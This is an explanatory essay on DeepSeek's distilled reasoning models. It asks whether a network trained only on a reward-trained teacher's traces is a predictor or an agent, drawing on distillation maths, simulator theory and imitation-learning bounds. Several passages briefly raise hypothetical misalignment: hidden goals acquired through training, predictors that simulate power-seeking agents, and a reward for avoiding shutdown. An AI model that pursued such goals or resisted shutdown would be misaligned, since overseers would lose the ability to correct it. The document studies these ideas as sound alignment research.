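# Whether distilled reasoning models are predictors or agents

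## How a distilled reasoning model is trained

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Developers can produce one by rewarding a model for correct answers. They can also use distillation, which trains a model to predict solutions written by another model that has already been trained with such rewards. The model that writes the solutions is called the teacher, the model trained on them is the student, and the written reasoning and answer for one problem are called a trace.

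DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the best-known students in January 2025 under the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill. It trained all six only to predict text and never rewarded them for solving problems correctly. However, the text came largely from a model that DeepSeek had rewarded for right answers, which makes the students an awkward case for theories of what language models are. Here, a system counts as a predictor if the best explanation of its outputs is that it estimates what some source of data would produce next, and as an agent if the best explanation is that it chooses its outputs for their effect on some outcome. The students' training fits the definition of a predictor, but their output is full of checks and second attempts, which looks more like the work of an agent.

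### One problem under three kinds of training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a sample of DeepSeek's training data, a math problem with a full trace. Positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number. The minimum is √(n⁴ + 289). If that equals a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289, and the only factors that fit are 1 and 289. So n² = 144, n = 12 and S₁₂ = 145.

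Suppose first that a human solution to this problem sits on a web page. In next-token training the model receives the text up to some point, gives its probabilities, and incurs a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If it gave "12" a probability of 0.5, the loss there is 0.69; at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that the loss falls. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, build the objective from one such loss for every token of a text:

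$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \;-\; \cdots$$

where x is the problem, y the text that follows it, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and π_θ the model with weights θ. Training lowers the average of this sum over 𝒟, the collection of training texts. Averaged over tokens, it is the next-token loss. Nothing in it refers to truth. A page that gave the answer as 13 would push the model towards 13, and a "therefore" in the middle of the solution counts as much as the answer does.

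The letter π stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the action is the next token and the situation is the text so far. Every language model is a policy in this sense, however it was trained, so calling one a policy implies nothing about whether it is an agent.

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. DeepSeek applied it to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (the model from which further training starts) with 671 billion parameters, and named the result R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote sixteen solutions. A program compared each final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and a second reward went to solutions that put their reasoning between the prescribed tags. The algorithm then scored every attempt against its group:

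$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the sixteen attempts end in 12 and all sixteen keep to the format, the four correct ones get a score of about 1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the failures less probable, within limits that keep each step small. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning itself, so a muddled derivation that ends in 12 gets the same reward as a clean one.

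Over 10,400 steps of this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. These habits drew on the base model's web training text, which DeepSeek notes already contained a good deal of mathematical reasoning, some of it in answers written by OpenAI's models.

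Distillation keeps the next-token loss described above and changes only 𝒟, replacing the human solution with a trace from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The printed trace for this problem tries a geometric picture, switches to Lagrange multipliers and reaches √(n⁴ + 289). After a comment that this seems too simple, it rechecks the steps and continues to 12. The student trains to predict the whole trace, including the doubt. It receives only the text, not the probabilities the teacher gave to other continuations. Whether 12 is correct matters only before training, when DeepSeek decides which traces to keep.

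### Who wrote the 800,000 samples

The appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't quite support the common description of the students as models trained purely on the outputs of R1, the model that DeepSeek released alongside them. The discrepancy comes from how DeepSeek built R1.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand "cold start" traces. These were R1-Zero solutions, some rewritten by human annotators in a conversational style and others rewritten by a language model to match. DeepSeek then applied a first stage of reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and an extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the model) to write a large set of traces, and trained the base model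 on these plus other data. A second stage of reinforcement learning, which added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, produced R1.

The students' reasoning data came from the checkpoint in the middle of this sequence, after the first reinforcement learning stage. Elsewhere in the same appendix, DeepSeek describes the samples more loosely as generated with R1. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, also took R1 itself to be the source, but warned that DeepSeek had not fully disclosed its method. The checkpoint account is more detailed and so deserves more weight. If it is right, the teacher had been trained with rewards for correctness and consistent language, but not yet with rewards for pleasing users.

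DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. When no simple rule could check an answer, it had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the answer with a reference. It also removed responses whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. The students therefore trained on the teacher's successes, including some where it made a mistake and corrected it, rather than on a representative sample of its behaviour. DeepSeek used the correctness check only to select this training text, not to grade the students' own responses.

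This process produced about 600,000 samples. Roughly 200,000 more, covering tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, came from the pipeline behind DeepSeek-V3, and some of these were reused from V3's own training set. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write out reasoning before its answer. DeepSeek counts 804,745 samples in total, of which 22% are in the "general" category. These samples average only about 1,400 tokens, compared with 6,100 for mathematics, so they supply about 6% of the tokens. The V3 pipeline's share would be somewhat higher if some of its software-engineering samples are counted under "code". If every token counts equally in the loss, well over four-fifths of what the students learned from can fairly be described as a reinforcement-learned reasoner's traces.

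The first-person voice of the traces is partly DeepSeek's design. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I", and DeepSeek cautions that the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering. When a student model writes "Hmm, okay, let me break this down", it is reproducing a style that annotators helped choose, so such phrases are weak evidence about its inner workings.

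According to the appendix, DeepSeek made R1 by training the base model afresh on these same 800,000 samples, then running a last stage of reinforcement learning. Before that last stage, R1 was a distilled model in the full sense, and it already scored 78.1% on AIME 2024. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and raised the score to 79.8%, so on mathematics at least, R1 performs only slightly better than a large student of its own earlier checkpoint.

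### What the students can do

DeepSeek trained the six students for two to three passes over the data and omitted reinforcement learning to show what distillation achieves by itself. Five students started as base models from the Qwen and Llama families. The largest started as an instruction-tuned Llama, so it had already been trained beyond the base-model stage before distillation. The scores below are the percentages of single attempts that succeed. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming tasks.

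| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 |

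The checkpoint that generated the traces appears to be the one DeepSeek lists at 74.0% on AIME, barely above the score of its 32-billion-parameter student. GPT-4o, a leading model of the time without this kind of reasoning, scored 9.3%.

DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning alone could bring the 32B model to this level. It trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, for more than 10,000 steps with rewards on mathematics, code and science questions. The distilled model scored higher than this one on four benchmarks: 72.6% against 47.0% on AIME, 94.3% against 91.6% on MATH-500, 57.2% against 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, and 62.1% against 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

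The student had an advantage in this comparison because its training data came from a model about twenty times its size that had been trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more efficient way to make small models reason, but that going beyond existing abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The comparison also shows that skill at reaching correct answers can't be used to tell agents from predictors, since the model trained only by prediction was more skilled than the one trained with reward.

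DeepSeek has not published the 800,000 samples, so outside researchers work with open collections of R1 traces. Models trained on these collections reproduce the main result. Zhang and colleagues list one project, AM, that trained the same 32B base model on 1.4 million open samples and reached 72.7% on AIME 2024. The number of traces that pass the filter depends heavily on the checker. For Bespoke-Stratos, another open collection, replacing a rule-based check of mathematical answers with a language model judge raised the share of traces kept from 25% to 73%.

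### Distillation in 2026

Those results date from early 2025. Training on traces remains common, sometimes as preparation for reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues treat it as a foundation for reasoning ability, and one line of research they review reweights the loss so that the trained model is a better starting point for reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was trained on curated traces alone, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus was also trained with reinforcement learning.

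A known weakness of training on a fixed set of traces is that the student learns from the teacher's text but must later continue its own. If it wrongly writes that 289 is 7 times 41, no stored trace shows how to continue from that mistake. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) connects this to an older result about imitation, which is that a small error rate ε on the expert's own path can, in the worst case, lead to a total error that grows as εT² over T steps. Mathematical traces run to thousands of steps, yet the students' scores show that actual results can be far better than the worst case.

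On-policy distillation deals with the mismatch by letting the student write the text and using the teacher's probabilities to score it. After the false factorisation, the teacher reads the student's solution so far, error and all, and may give a high probability to a token that begins a correction. The standard objective, in the form given in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), is

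$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where π_T is the teacher and D_KL measures how far apart the two models' distributions for token t lie, given the problem and the student's text before that token. It is zero when they agree, and it grows large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. One can also read the objective as reinforcement learning in which the teacher supplies a reward for every token, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) points out, and that blurs the line between copying and optimising.

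The method began as a cheap way to make small models reason, but several developers now use it to finish their large flagship models. According to DeepSeek's model card for its V4 series, whose largest member has 1.6 trillion parameters, the company first trained separate experts with supervised data and reinforcement learning, then combined them into one model by on-policy distillation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists in this way with no reward in the objective, on the grounds that each specialist's probabilities already carry its reward implicitly. The recipe in *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialists and also switches off the rewards from answer-checking programs. In this text, "distillation" without a qualifier still means training on a fixed set of the teacher's traces, as with the R1 students.

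There are three views on whether such a student is a predictor of its teacher's text or an agent in its own right. The first is that the training objective determines the answer, so a network trained only to predict text is a predictor, however purposeful the text's author was. The second is that a policy that makes an agent's choices is an agent, whatever loss it was trained on. The third is that the answer depends on what the network computes to produce each token, and that neither the loss nor the behaviour is enough to settle it.

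## The case that a prediction objective makes a predictor

A network can lower its next-token loss only by bringing its probabilities closer to the frequencies with which tokens follow one another in the training text. The loss is calculated the same way whether a person, a weather station or a model rewarded for right answers produced that text. Someone who takes this view can therefore grant that the teacher was an agent and still hold that the student only estimates what that agent would write.

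### Where the loss reaches its minimum

Suppose that in the trace about S₁₂, just after finding that n² = 144, the teacher would continue with "12" 80% of the time and with "Wait" 20% of the time. A student that gives these tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms). A student that gives each of them 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A third student gives "12" a probability of 0.99 and "Wait" 0.01, and its loss is 0.93. This student gives the right answer the highest probability but has the highest average loss, because it incurs a loss of 4.6 the one time in five that the teacher continues with "Wait".

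The same holds for whole traces. Writing −log π_θ as −log π_T + log(π_T/π_θ) and averaging over the teacher's text splits the loss in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = H(\pi_T) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

$$H(\pi_T) = -\sum_y \pi_T(y\mid x)\log \pi_T(y\mid x), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_T(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

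H is the teacher's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its writing is. It is 0.50 in the example, and changing the student does not affect it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is 0 for the student that matches the teacher, 0.19 for the undecided one and 0.43 for the overconfident one. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the loss is lowest only when the student matches the teacher's distribution, whatever process produced that distribution.

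The order of the two models in D_KL matters. Here the average is over text the teacher writes, so the student incurs a large loss if it gives very low probability to any of that text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes ordinary supervised training in the same terms, as minimising the divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. On-policy distillation reverses the order and averages over the student's text.

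DeepSeek's filter changes the target slightly. Since DeepSeek kept only correct reasoning traces, the students' loss is lowest when they match the teacher's distribution given a correct answer. That is an odd thing to predict, but it is a well-defined distribution. If the teacher solves a problem three times in four, the probability of each correct trace is multiplied by 4/3 and that of each wrong trace falls to zero. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are wary of this kind of selection in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an analysis of language models as predictors. They think that fine-tuning on outputs chosen for high reward is probably much the same as reinforcement learning. They worry most about models trained on their own outputs, which DeepSeek's students were not.

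### Two premises that distillation restores

Two mathematical theories describe the inside of a trained network, and both usually assume it was fitted to a fixed source. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, concerns how the geometry of the low-loss weights determines what a model learns. In its standard form, it assumes a logarithmic loss and samples from a fixed distribution. After n samples, the free energy of a region of weights is then roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ measures the complexity of its solutions. Regions with low free energy dominate, so the model tends to learn simple solutions while data are scarce and more accurate ones later.

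Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of physics, studies what an ideal predictor of a fixed random process must keep track of.

Reinforcement learning breaks both premises. R1-Zero generated its own training text, so every update changed the distribution of the next batch, and DeepSeek weighted that text by reward. DeepSeek trained the students with the plain log loss on 800,000 samples fixed in advance. The theories can therefore apply to a student even where they don't apply to its teacher. However, the students had already trained on a different body of text, so their data distribution was fixed only within each stage. On-policy distillation also lacks a fixed distribution, because the student's own text enters the training set.

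The central concept in computational mechanics, for this purpose, is the belief state. Imagine the source of a text as something that moves among hidden states, each of which makes some tokens more likely than others. A reader sees only the tokens. The belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far, and each new token updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\sum_s b_t(s)\,P(y_{t+1}, s' \mid s)}{\sum_{s,s''} b_t(s)\,P(y_{t+1}, s'' \mid s)}$$

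where b_t(s) is the probability of state s after t tokens, and P(y, s′ | s) is the chance that a source in state s emits token y and moves to s′.

Suppose the teacher works through each problem in either a careful or a hasty mode. It writes "Wait" after 30% of its intermediate results in careful mode and after 5% in hasty mode. With no other evidence, the two modes are equally likely, and the best estimate of the probability of "Wait" is 17.5%. Once a "Wait" has appeared, the probability of careful mode rises to 86%, and the best estimate of the probability of another "Wait" after the next result rises to 26%. A predictor that ignored the mode would keep predicting 17.5% and would have a higher loss.

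An ideal predictor has to distinguish any two belief states that imply different futures. A network at the minimum of its loss must therefore compute something equivalent to the belief state, so the predictor view applies to the network's internal structure as well as its outputs. Later sections address the separate questions of whether real networks hold belief states at all and whether the hidden states of a reasoning model include its goals.

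### The agent as a character

The simulator view, which began with the pseudonymous writer janus, would explain how the student could be a predictor and still produce purposeful text. It treats the agent in the text as a character and the network as the thing that produces characters. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) states the hypothesis that a model with a text-prediction objective will simulate the processes that created its text, if training optimises it strongly enough. The paper adds a second hypothesis from janus, that such a model can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill. In its example, a model writing a story about a hero also supplies the enemies who thwart the hero, because stories usually contain them, so the model's predictions don't serve the hero's goals.

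Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The camera is the whole route from the world to the training set, including the scraping and filtering of web pages. To predict its output well, a model has to form something like a belief state about the hidden facts behind it. A prompt is evidence about those facts. Given the first half of a proof, the model infers what sort of author and setting would have produced it, and continues accordingly.

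Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role play with large language models* (2023), use the game of twenty questions to illustrate their description of chatbots in terms of role play. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start. A model may pick nothing and have only a distribution over objects until the reveal. If the user asks it to reveal the object several times, it can name a different one each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

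The most recent statement of the view, *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, concerns the assistants now in use. It argues that a network learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, so that users interact with something roughly like a character in a story. In a companion post, *persona selection model*, Anthropic cautions that later training might also give the network goals beyond producing plausible text, and that longer and more intensive later training might make future systems less like personas.

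None of these works is about distilled reasoning models, but their arguments extend easily to such models. The students' "camera" is DeepSeek's pipeline of teacher, correctness check and filters, and the character is a reasoner that double-checks its work. Anthropic's doubts also apply less to the students than to most assistants, because DeepSeek didn't train them with reinforcement learning, which could have added goals of their own. But if reward training made the teacher unlike any persona in web text, the students can't just select the teacher's persona from their repertoire and have to learn parts of it from the traces.

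A predictor can still cause harm through a character it simulates. Scott Alexander, in *Janus' Simulators*, sees little to fear from a pure text predictor, which wouldn't call a librarian to find out what comes next in a manuscript. But he does see danger in a simulator that successfully simulates an agent, because the agent may have bad goals. Hubinger and colleagues likewise want predictive models to predict humans and warn against having them predict other AI systems, which is what distillation from R1's checkpoint does.

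### Good prediction and bad simulation

In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that language models are predictors but objects to calling them simulators. A model's probabilities for the next token mix together all the authors who might have written the text so far, whereas "simulator" suggests that the model imitates a single author. Greenblatt's example is a news story that opens with Senator John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. Greenblatt estimated that an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, assigned a probability of about 90% to the text coming from the satirical paper *The Onion*, but nothing in the prompt identifies which of the paper's writers wrote it. Shanahan's guessing game illustrates the same point, and several defenders of the simulator view accept it. For a distilled student, the difference between imitating one author and mixing many is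 smaller than usual, because one teacher wrote most of the text and only the teacher's path through the problem is uncertain.

Greenblatt's other argument is stronger here. A model can predict text very well and still generate it badly. Suppose someone adds to a model's vocabulary a token that never occurs in the data, and gives it a 1% chance at every step. The average loss rises by only 0.01 nats per token, but a generated text of 1,000 tokens will almost certainly contain the new token (probability 0.99996). After that token, the model could generate anything without affecting its training loss, because no training text contains the token. Only a model that exactly minimizes the loss must generate text with the same distribution as the data.

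This worst case grows with the length of the trace. A gap of 0.01 nats per token is hardly visible in a loss curve, but it adds up to about 61 nats over a DeepSeek mathematical trace of average length. The students' high scores show that nothing this extreme usually happens, but not that a student continues as the teacher would once it has written something the teacher would be unlikely to write.

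In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the assumption that a model trained on human text need be no cleverer than the humans who wrote it. He pointed out that predicting what someone writes can be harder than writing it. Someone who picks the primes 89 and 97 can easily multiply them and write "8633 = 89 × 97", but a model that reads "8633 =" has to factorise the number to predict the rest. If the primes were large enough, no known method could factorise their product, though multiplying them would still be easy.

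In distillation, the teacher that writes the text is usually more capable than the student. DeepSeek's teacher is much larger than its students, though the gap is narrower than the parameter counts suggest, because the teacher uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token, fewer than the largest student uses. A trace is also easier to predict than Yudkowsky's list of primes. The teacher writes down the factor pairs of 289 before it states that n = 12, so the student can read most of the intermediate results it needs. Predicting each token then takes roughly as much computation as the teacher used to produce it, which a small network can sometimes match. When it can't, the student may learn what a correct step looks like without learning the computation behind it.

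### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

A bolder version of the predictor view covers the teacher as well. It rests on a result that Korbak and colleagues set out for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a charge for moving away from a reference model π₀:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here r(y) is the reward for output y and β sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this objective is

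$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives it for whole sequences of actions. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β D_KL(π‖π*), and since β log Z doesn't depend on π, the maximum comes where the remaining divergence is zero.

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the weight of each correct solution by e², or 7.39, and leaves the weights of wrong ones unchanged. The correct solutions then have a total weight of 0.739 and the wrong ones 0.9, so the success rate rises to 0.739/1.639, or 45%. The correct solutions keep the same probabilities relative to each other, so if the base model's correct solutions used algebra three times as often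 as geometry, the trained model's do too.

This formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and e^{r/β} as the strength of the evidence. On this reading, reinforcement learning yields the base model's prediction of a text, given evidence that the text scores well. Hubinger and colleagues call a closely related idea the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis, and consider it plausible but uncertain. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends the formula to rewards for checkable answers, since only the source of r changes, but notes that practical algorithms such as DeepSeek's only approximate this objective. If the result described the teacher accurately, a distilled student would be a predictor of another predictor's output.

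DeepSeek's settings make it hard to maintain that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leaves the model a predictor. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the penalty coefficient β as 0.001 for R1-Zero. The multiplier for correct solutions is then e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the ideal policy is effectively the base model restricted to its correct answers. That would still count as a form of prediction, but such a weak penalty does little to hold training to the ideal policy. Going from 10% success to certainty in the ideal way requires a divergence of 2.3 nats, which incurs a penalty of 0.0023. A policy that strayed 50 nats from the reference model would lose only 0.05, a twentieth of the reward for one correct answer.

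DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, about 25 times in all. In theory, if every period reached its ideal policy, the multipliers would compound and the final policy would still be a reweighted base model. With β at 0.5, the success rate would rise from 10% to 45%, 86% and then 98%. In practice, each replacement also removes the penalty on any drift from the last 400 steps, including changes that were not needed to increase the reward. DeepSeek says it made the updates partly because a policy can diverge significantly from the initial reference over thousands of steps. The first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which produced the students' teacher, used the same β and schedule.

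There is some evidence on the other side. Korbak and colleagues argue that reward training with no penalty collapses a model onto a few top-scoring outputs, but R1-Zero still produced good and varied solutions, although it mixed languages, so something kept it from collapsing. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that stopping early or limiting the size of each update can restrain a model much as an explicit penalty does, though they don't believe the formal result carries over to those cases. The reweighting formula is therefore a useful picture of how reward changes a model's existing tendencies, and weak evidence that R1's checkpoint was still a predictor. The case for the students doesn't depend on this, because their loss has its minimum at the teacher's distribution either way.

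### Students that stop short of the minimum

The case depends on the objective's minimum being relevant to real students, and they may end up far from it. DeepSeek's samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, which each student trained on two or three times. DeepSeek pre-trained its own base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many. A network with 1.5 billion parameters probably couldn't reproduce the teacher's distribution with any amount of training. It could at best reach the smallest divergence its capacity allows, and a short fine-tune may not get it that far.

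A defender of the view can reply that a student that predicts poorly is still a predictor. Each student began as a network fitted to text, mostly with the same kind of loss, and Hubinger and colleagues expect ordinary supervised fine-tuning to be largely continuous with pre-training. A student whose training stops early is then somewhere between a predictor of its earlier training text and a predictor of the teacher's traces. Its errors are errors of estimation, and even large ones don't suggest that it is pursuing an outcome. The larger students came close to the teacher's AIME score, and the smallest fell far short. But these scores don't measure the divergence between student and teacher, because two models can reach the same answers through quite different text.

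This reply is convincing about what the training optimizes for, but less so about what the network becomes. The theorems about belief states hold at the minimum of the loss, and Greenblatt's example shows how much networks can still differ when their loss is slightly higher. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that training on prediction might instead produce a collection of heuristics, or even an agent that predicts well only because that serves another goal. They favour the predictor because its goal is simple. A network that already models the world needs little extra machinery to output the most likely next observation, whereas a goal such as satisfying human preferences takes far more to specify.

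That argument was made for models that predict the whole web, and distillation sets a narrower task. Hubinger and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning might turn a predictor into an agent. Once a model has to predict only one very helpful character, training can discard everything except that character's core optimisation process and use that process directly to choose outputs. They propose mixing in pre-training text to prevent this. DeepSeek's students trained mainly on the reasoning traces of a single model. A student that predicted those traces by modelling the teacher could assign them the same probabilities as a student that had kept only the teacher's way of solving problems, and the two would then have the same next-token loss.

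## The case that a copy of an agent is an agent

Two students that give the same probabilities to every token will solve the same problems and make the same mistakes, whether or not one of them models the teacher internally. If behaviour decides what counts as an agent, this internal difference doesn't affect whether they are agents. The best explanation of the teacher's output is that the teacher chooses tokens to reach correct answers, and the same explanation fits any student with the same output.

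### Equal policies

A model's expected score on a problem x, under a reward function R, is

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

This sum depends on the model only through its policy π, and the loss that produced the policy doesn't appear in it. If student and teacher have the same policy on every problem, they have the same expected score under every reward function, including ones nobody has thought to measure, such as a reward for avoiding shutdown.

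A version of this holds for nearly equal policies. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* restates the standard result that if two distributions are within ε of each other in total variation distance, the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most 2ε. That average could be the share of answers that are correct or the share that are lies.

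Real students are unlikely to get close enough for this guarantee to help. Total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so using this bound to guarantee a distance below 0.05 requires a divergence below 0.005 nats over a whole trace. For a DeepSeek mathematical trace of average length, that is less than a millionth of a nat per token.

Bounds on learning from demonstrations don't guarantee a close copy either. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, a learner that copies an expert from N recorded runs can fall short of the expert's score by an amount that grows as |S|H²/N, up to a logarithmic factor, where |S| is the number of possible situations and H is the number of steps. For a language model, each distinct sequence of preceding text is a separate situation, so 800,000 traces cover almost none of them, and the students' good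 scores must come from generalising. The argument from equal policies is therefore sound for an ideal copy, but how strongly it applies to an actual student depends on how closely the student matches its teacher, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Text without an outside author

During training there is a fact about which token comes next, because the teacher has already written it. When the student solves a new problem, its own sampling settles which token comes next. Applying the next-token loss to the student's own text gives

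$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = H(\pi_\theta)$$

The loss on the teacher's text also included a divergence between the teacher and the student. When the student predicts its own output, that term is zero whatever the weights are, so even an untrained network predicts its own output as well as anything could. The fact that 12 is correct can therefore explain why the student writes "12" and not "13", but predictive accuracy can't.

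A defender of the predictor view can answer that the student is estimating what the teacher would write next. That is a real quantity, since DeepSeek could load the teacher's old checkpoint, give it the student's text and read off the probabilities. But on this view, oddly, a student makes a prediction error when it solves a problem that its teacher nearly always fails.

### Blindness to consequences

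The main objection to treating a copy as an agent is that a model trained by imitation chooses its outputs without regard to their effects. janus (2023) calls this consequence-blindness in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. Training on a fixed dataset encourages it, because the model's outputs cannot change the data.

A consequence-blind model can still look ahead. Predicting a chess move may require working out the opponent's replies, and training shapes a network's computation at early tokens partly to improve its predictions of later ones. But the model has no incentive to choose tokens that make the later text easier to predict. Caspar Oesterheld showed this with a toy model in a comment on the post, and the trace about S₁₂ also illustrates it. Suppose that "12", the teacher's usual continuation after n² = 144, leads to a short, predictable ending, while "Wait" leads to several hundred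 hard-to-predict tokens of checking. A model that chose tokens to make later text easier to predict would never write "Wait". In training, however, the stored trace continues the same way whatever the student predicts, so avoiding "Wait" would only raise the student's average loss. When R1-Zero wrote "Wait" in training, by contrast, it changed the text that followed and sometimes the reward.

Consequence-blindness does little to restrict a model's behaviour. As *How LLMs are and are not myopic* acknowledges, a consequence-blind model that predicts power-seeking people will write power-seeking text, although it seeks the power for the simulated person. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* faces the same difficulty with measurement, because a pretrained model could fail a test merely by imitating agents in its training data. Failures that imitation can't explain would therefore be more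 worrying.

A better reply for distilled students is that DeepSeek had already selected their training text by its consequences. Suppose the teacher writes "Wait" and checks its work in 10% of its attempts at a problem. Attempts with this check reach the right answer 80% of the time, and attempts without it 40%. Out of 1,000 attempts, DeepSeek's correctness filter keeps 80 with the check and 360 without, so the check appears in 18% of the stored traces. A student that matches these traces will check its work almost twice as often as the teacher did, because checking leads to right answers. Reinforcement learning had made a similar selection on a much larger scale before the teacher wrote any of this text.

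The teacher isn't sensitive to reward when it runs, either. Its weights are fixed after training, like the student's, and it receives no reward while solving a problem. Both models act on dispositions produced by past selection, though the student acquired them through copying that didn't depend on what they do. Cells also copy DNA without regard to what it does, and the animals that grow from it still behave purposefully.

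### The teacher's consequences and the student's

Selecting behaviour by its consequences still doesn't always produce the choices an agent would make for itself. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always earn a reward of 1. Opening with a heart earns 1 half the time, whatever the player picks afterwards, and every other sequence earns nothing.

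A model trained to predict players who pick at random is asked to play as a winner would. These players win after opening with a heart in a quarter of all games and by picking three diamonds in an eighth, so the model opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. If it opened with a diamond, it would pick two more and win, but its opening reflects the mistakes those players make later. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. More data of the same kind won't remove it, because the model already predicts those players perfectly.

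Retraining the model on its own winning games does remove it. Each round doubles the odds of a diamond opening, so the model's win rate rises from 67% to 75%, 83% and then 90%. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining converges on the best policy, and they found the expected improvement in small models trained on simple games.

Reinforcement learning trained R1's checkpoint on its own attempts over thousands of updates, so its choices should suit its skill at the steps that follow. A student copies those choices but is less able to carry them out. If the teacher starts with Lagrange multipliers because it rarely makes algebra mistakes, a student with 1.5 billion parameters may start the same way and get the algebra wrong. Just as random players made the model in the card game too cautious, a strong teacher could make a weak student too bold. One can still explain the student's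 choices by their consequences, but these are the consequences they had for the teacher.

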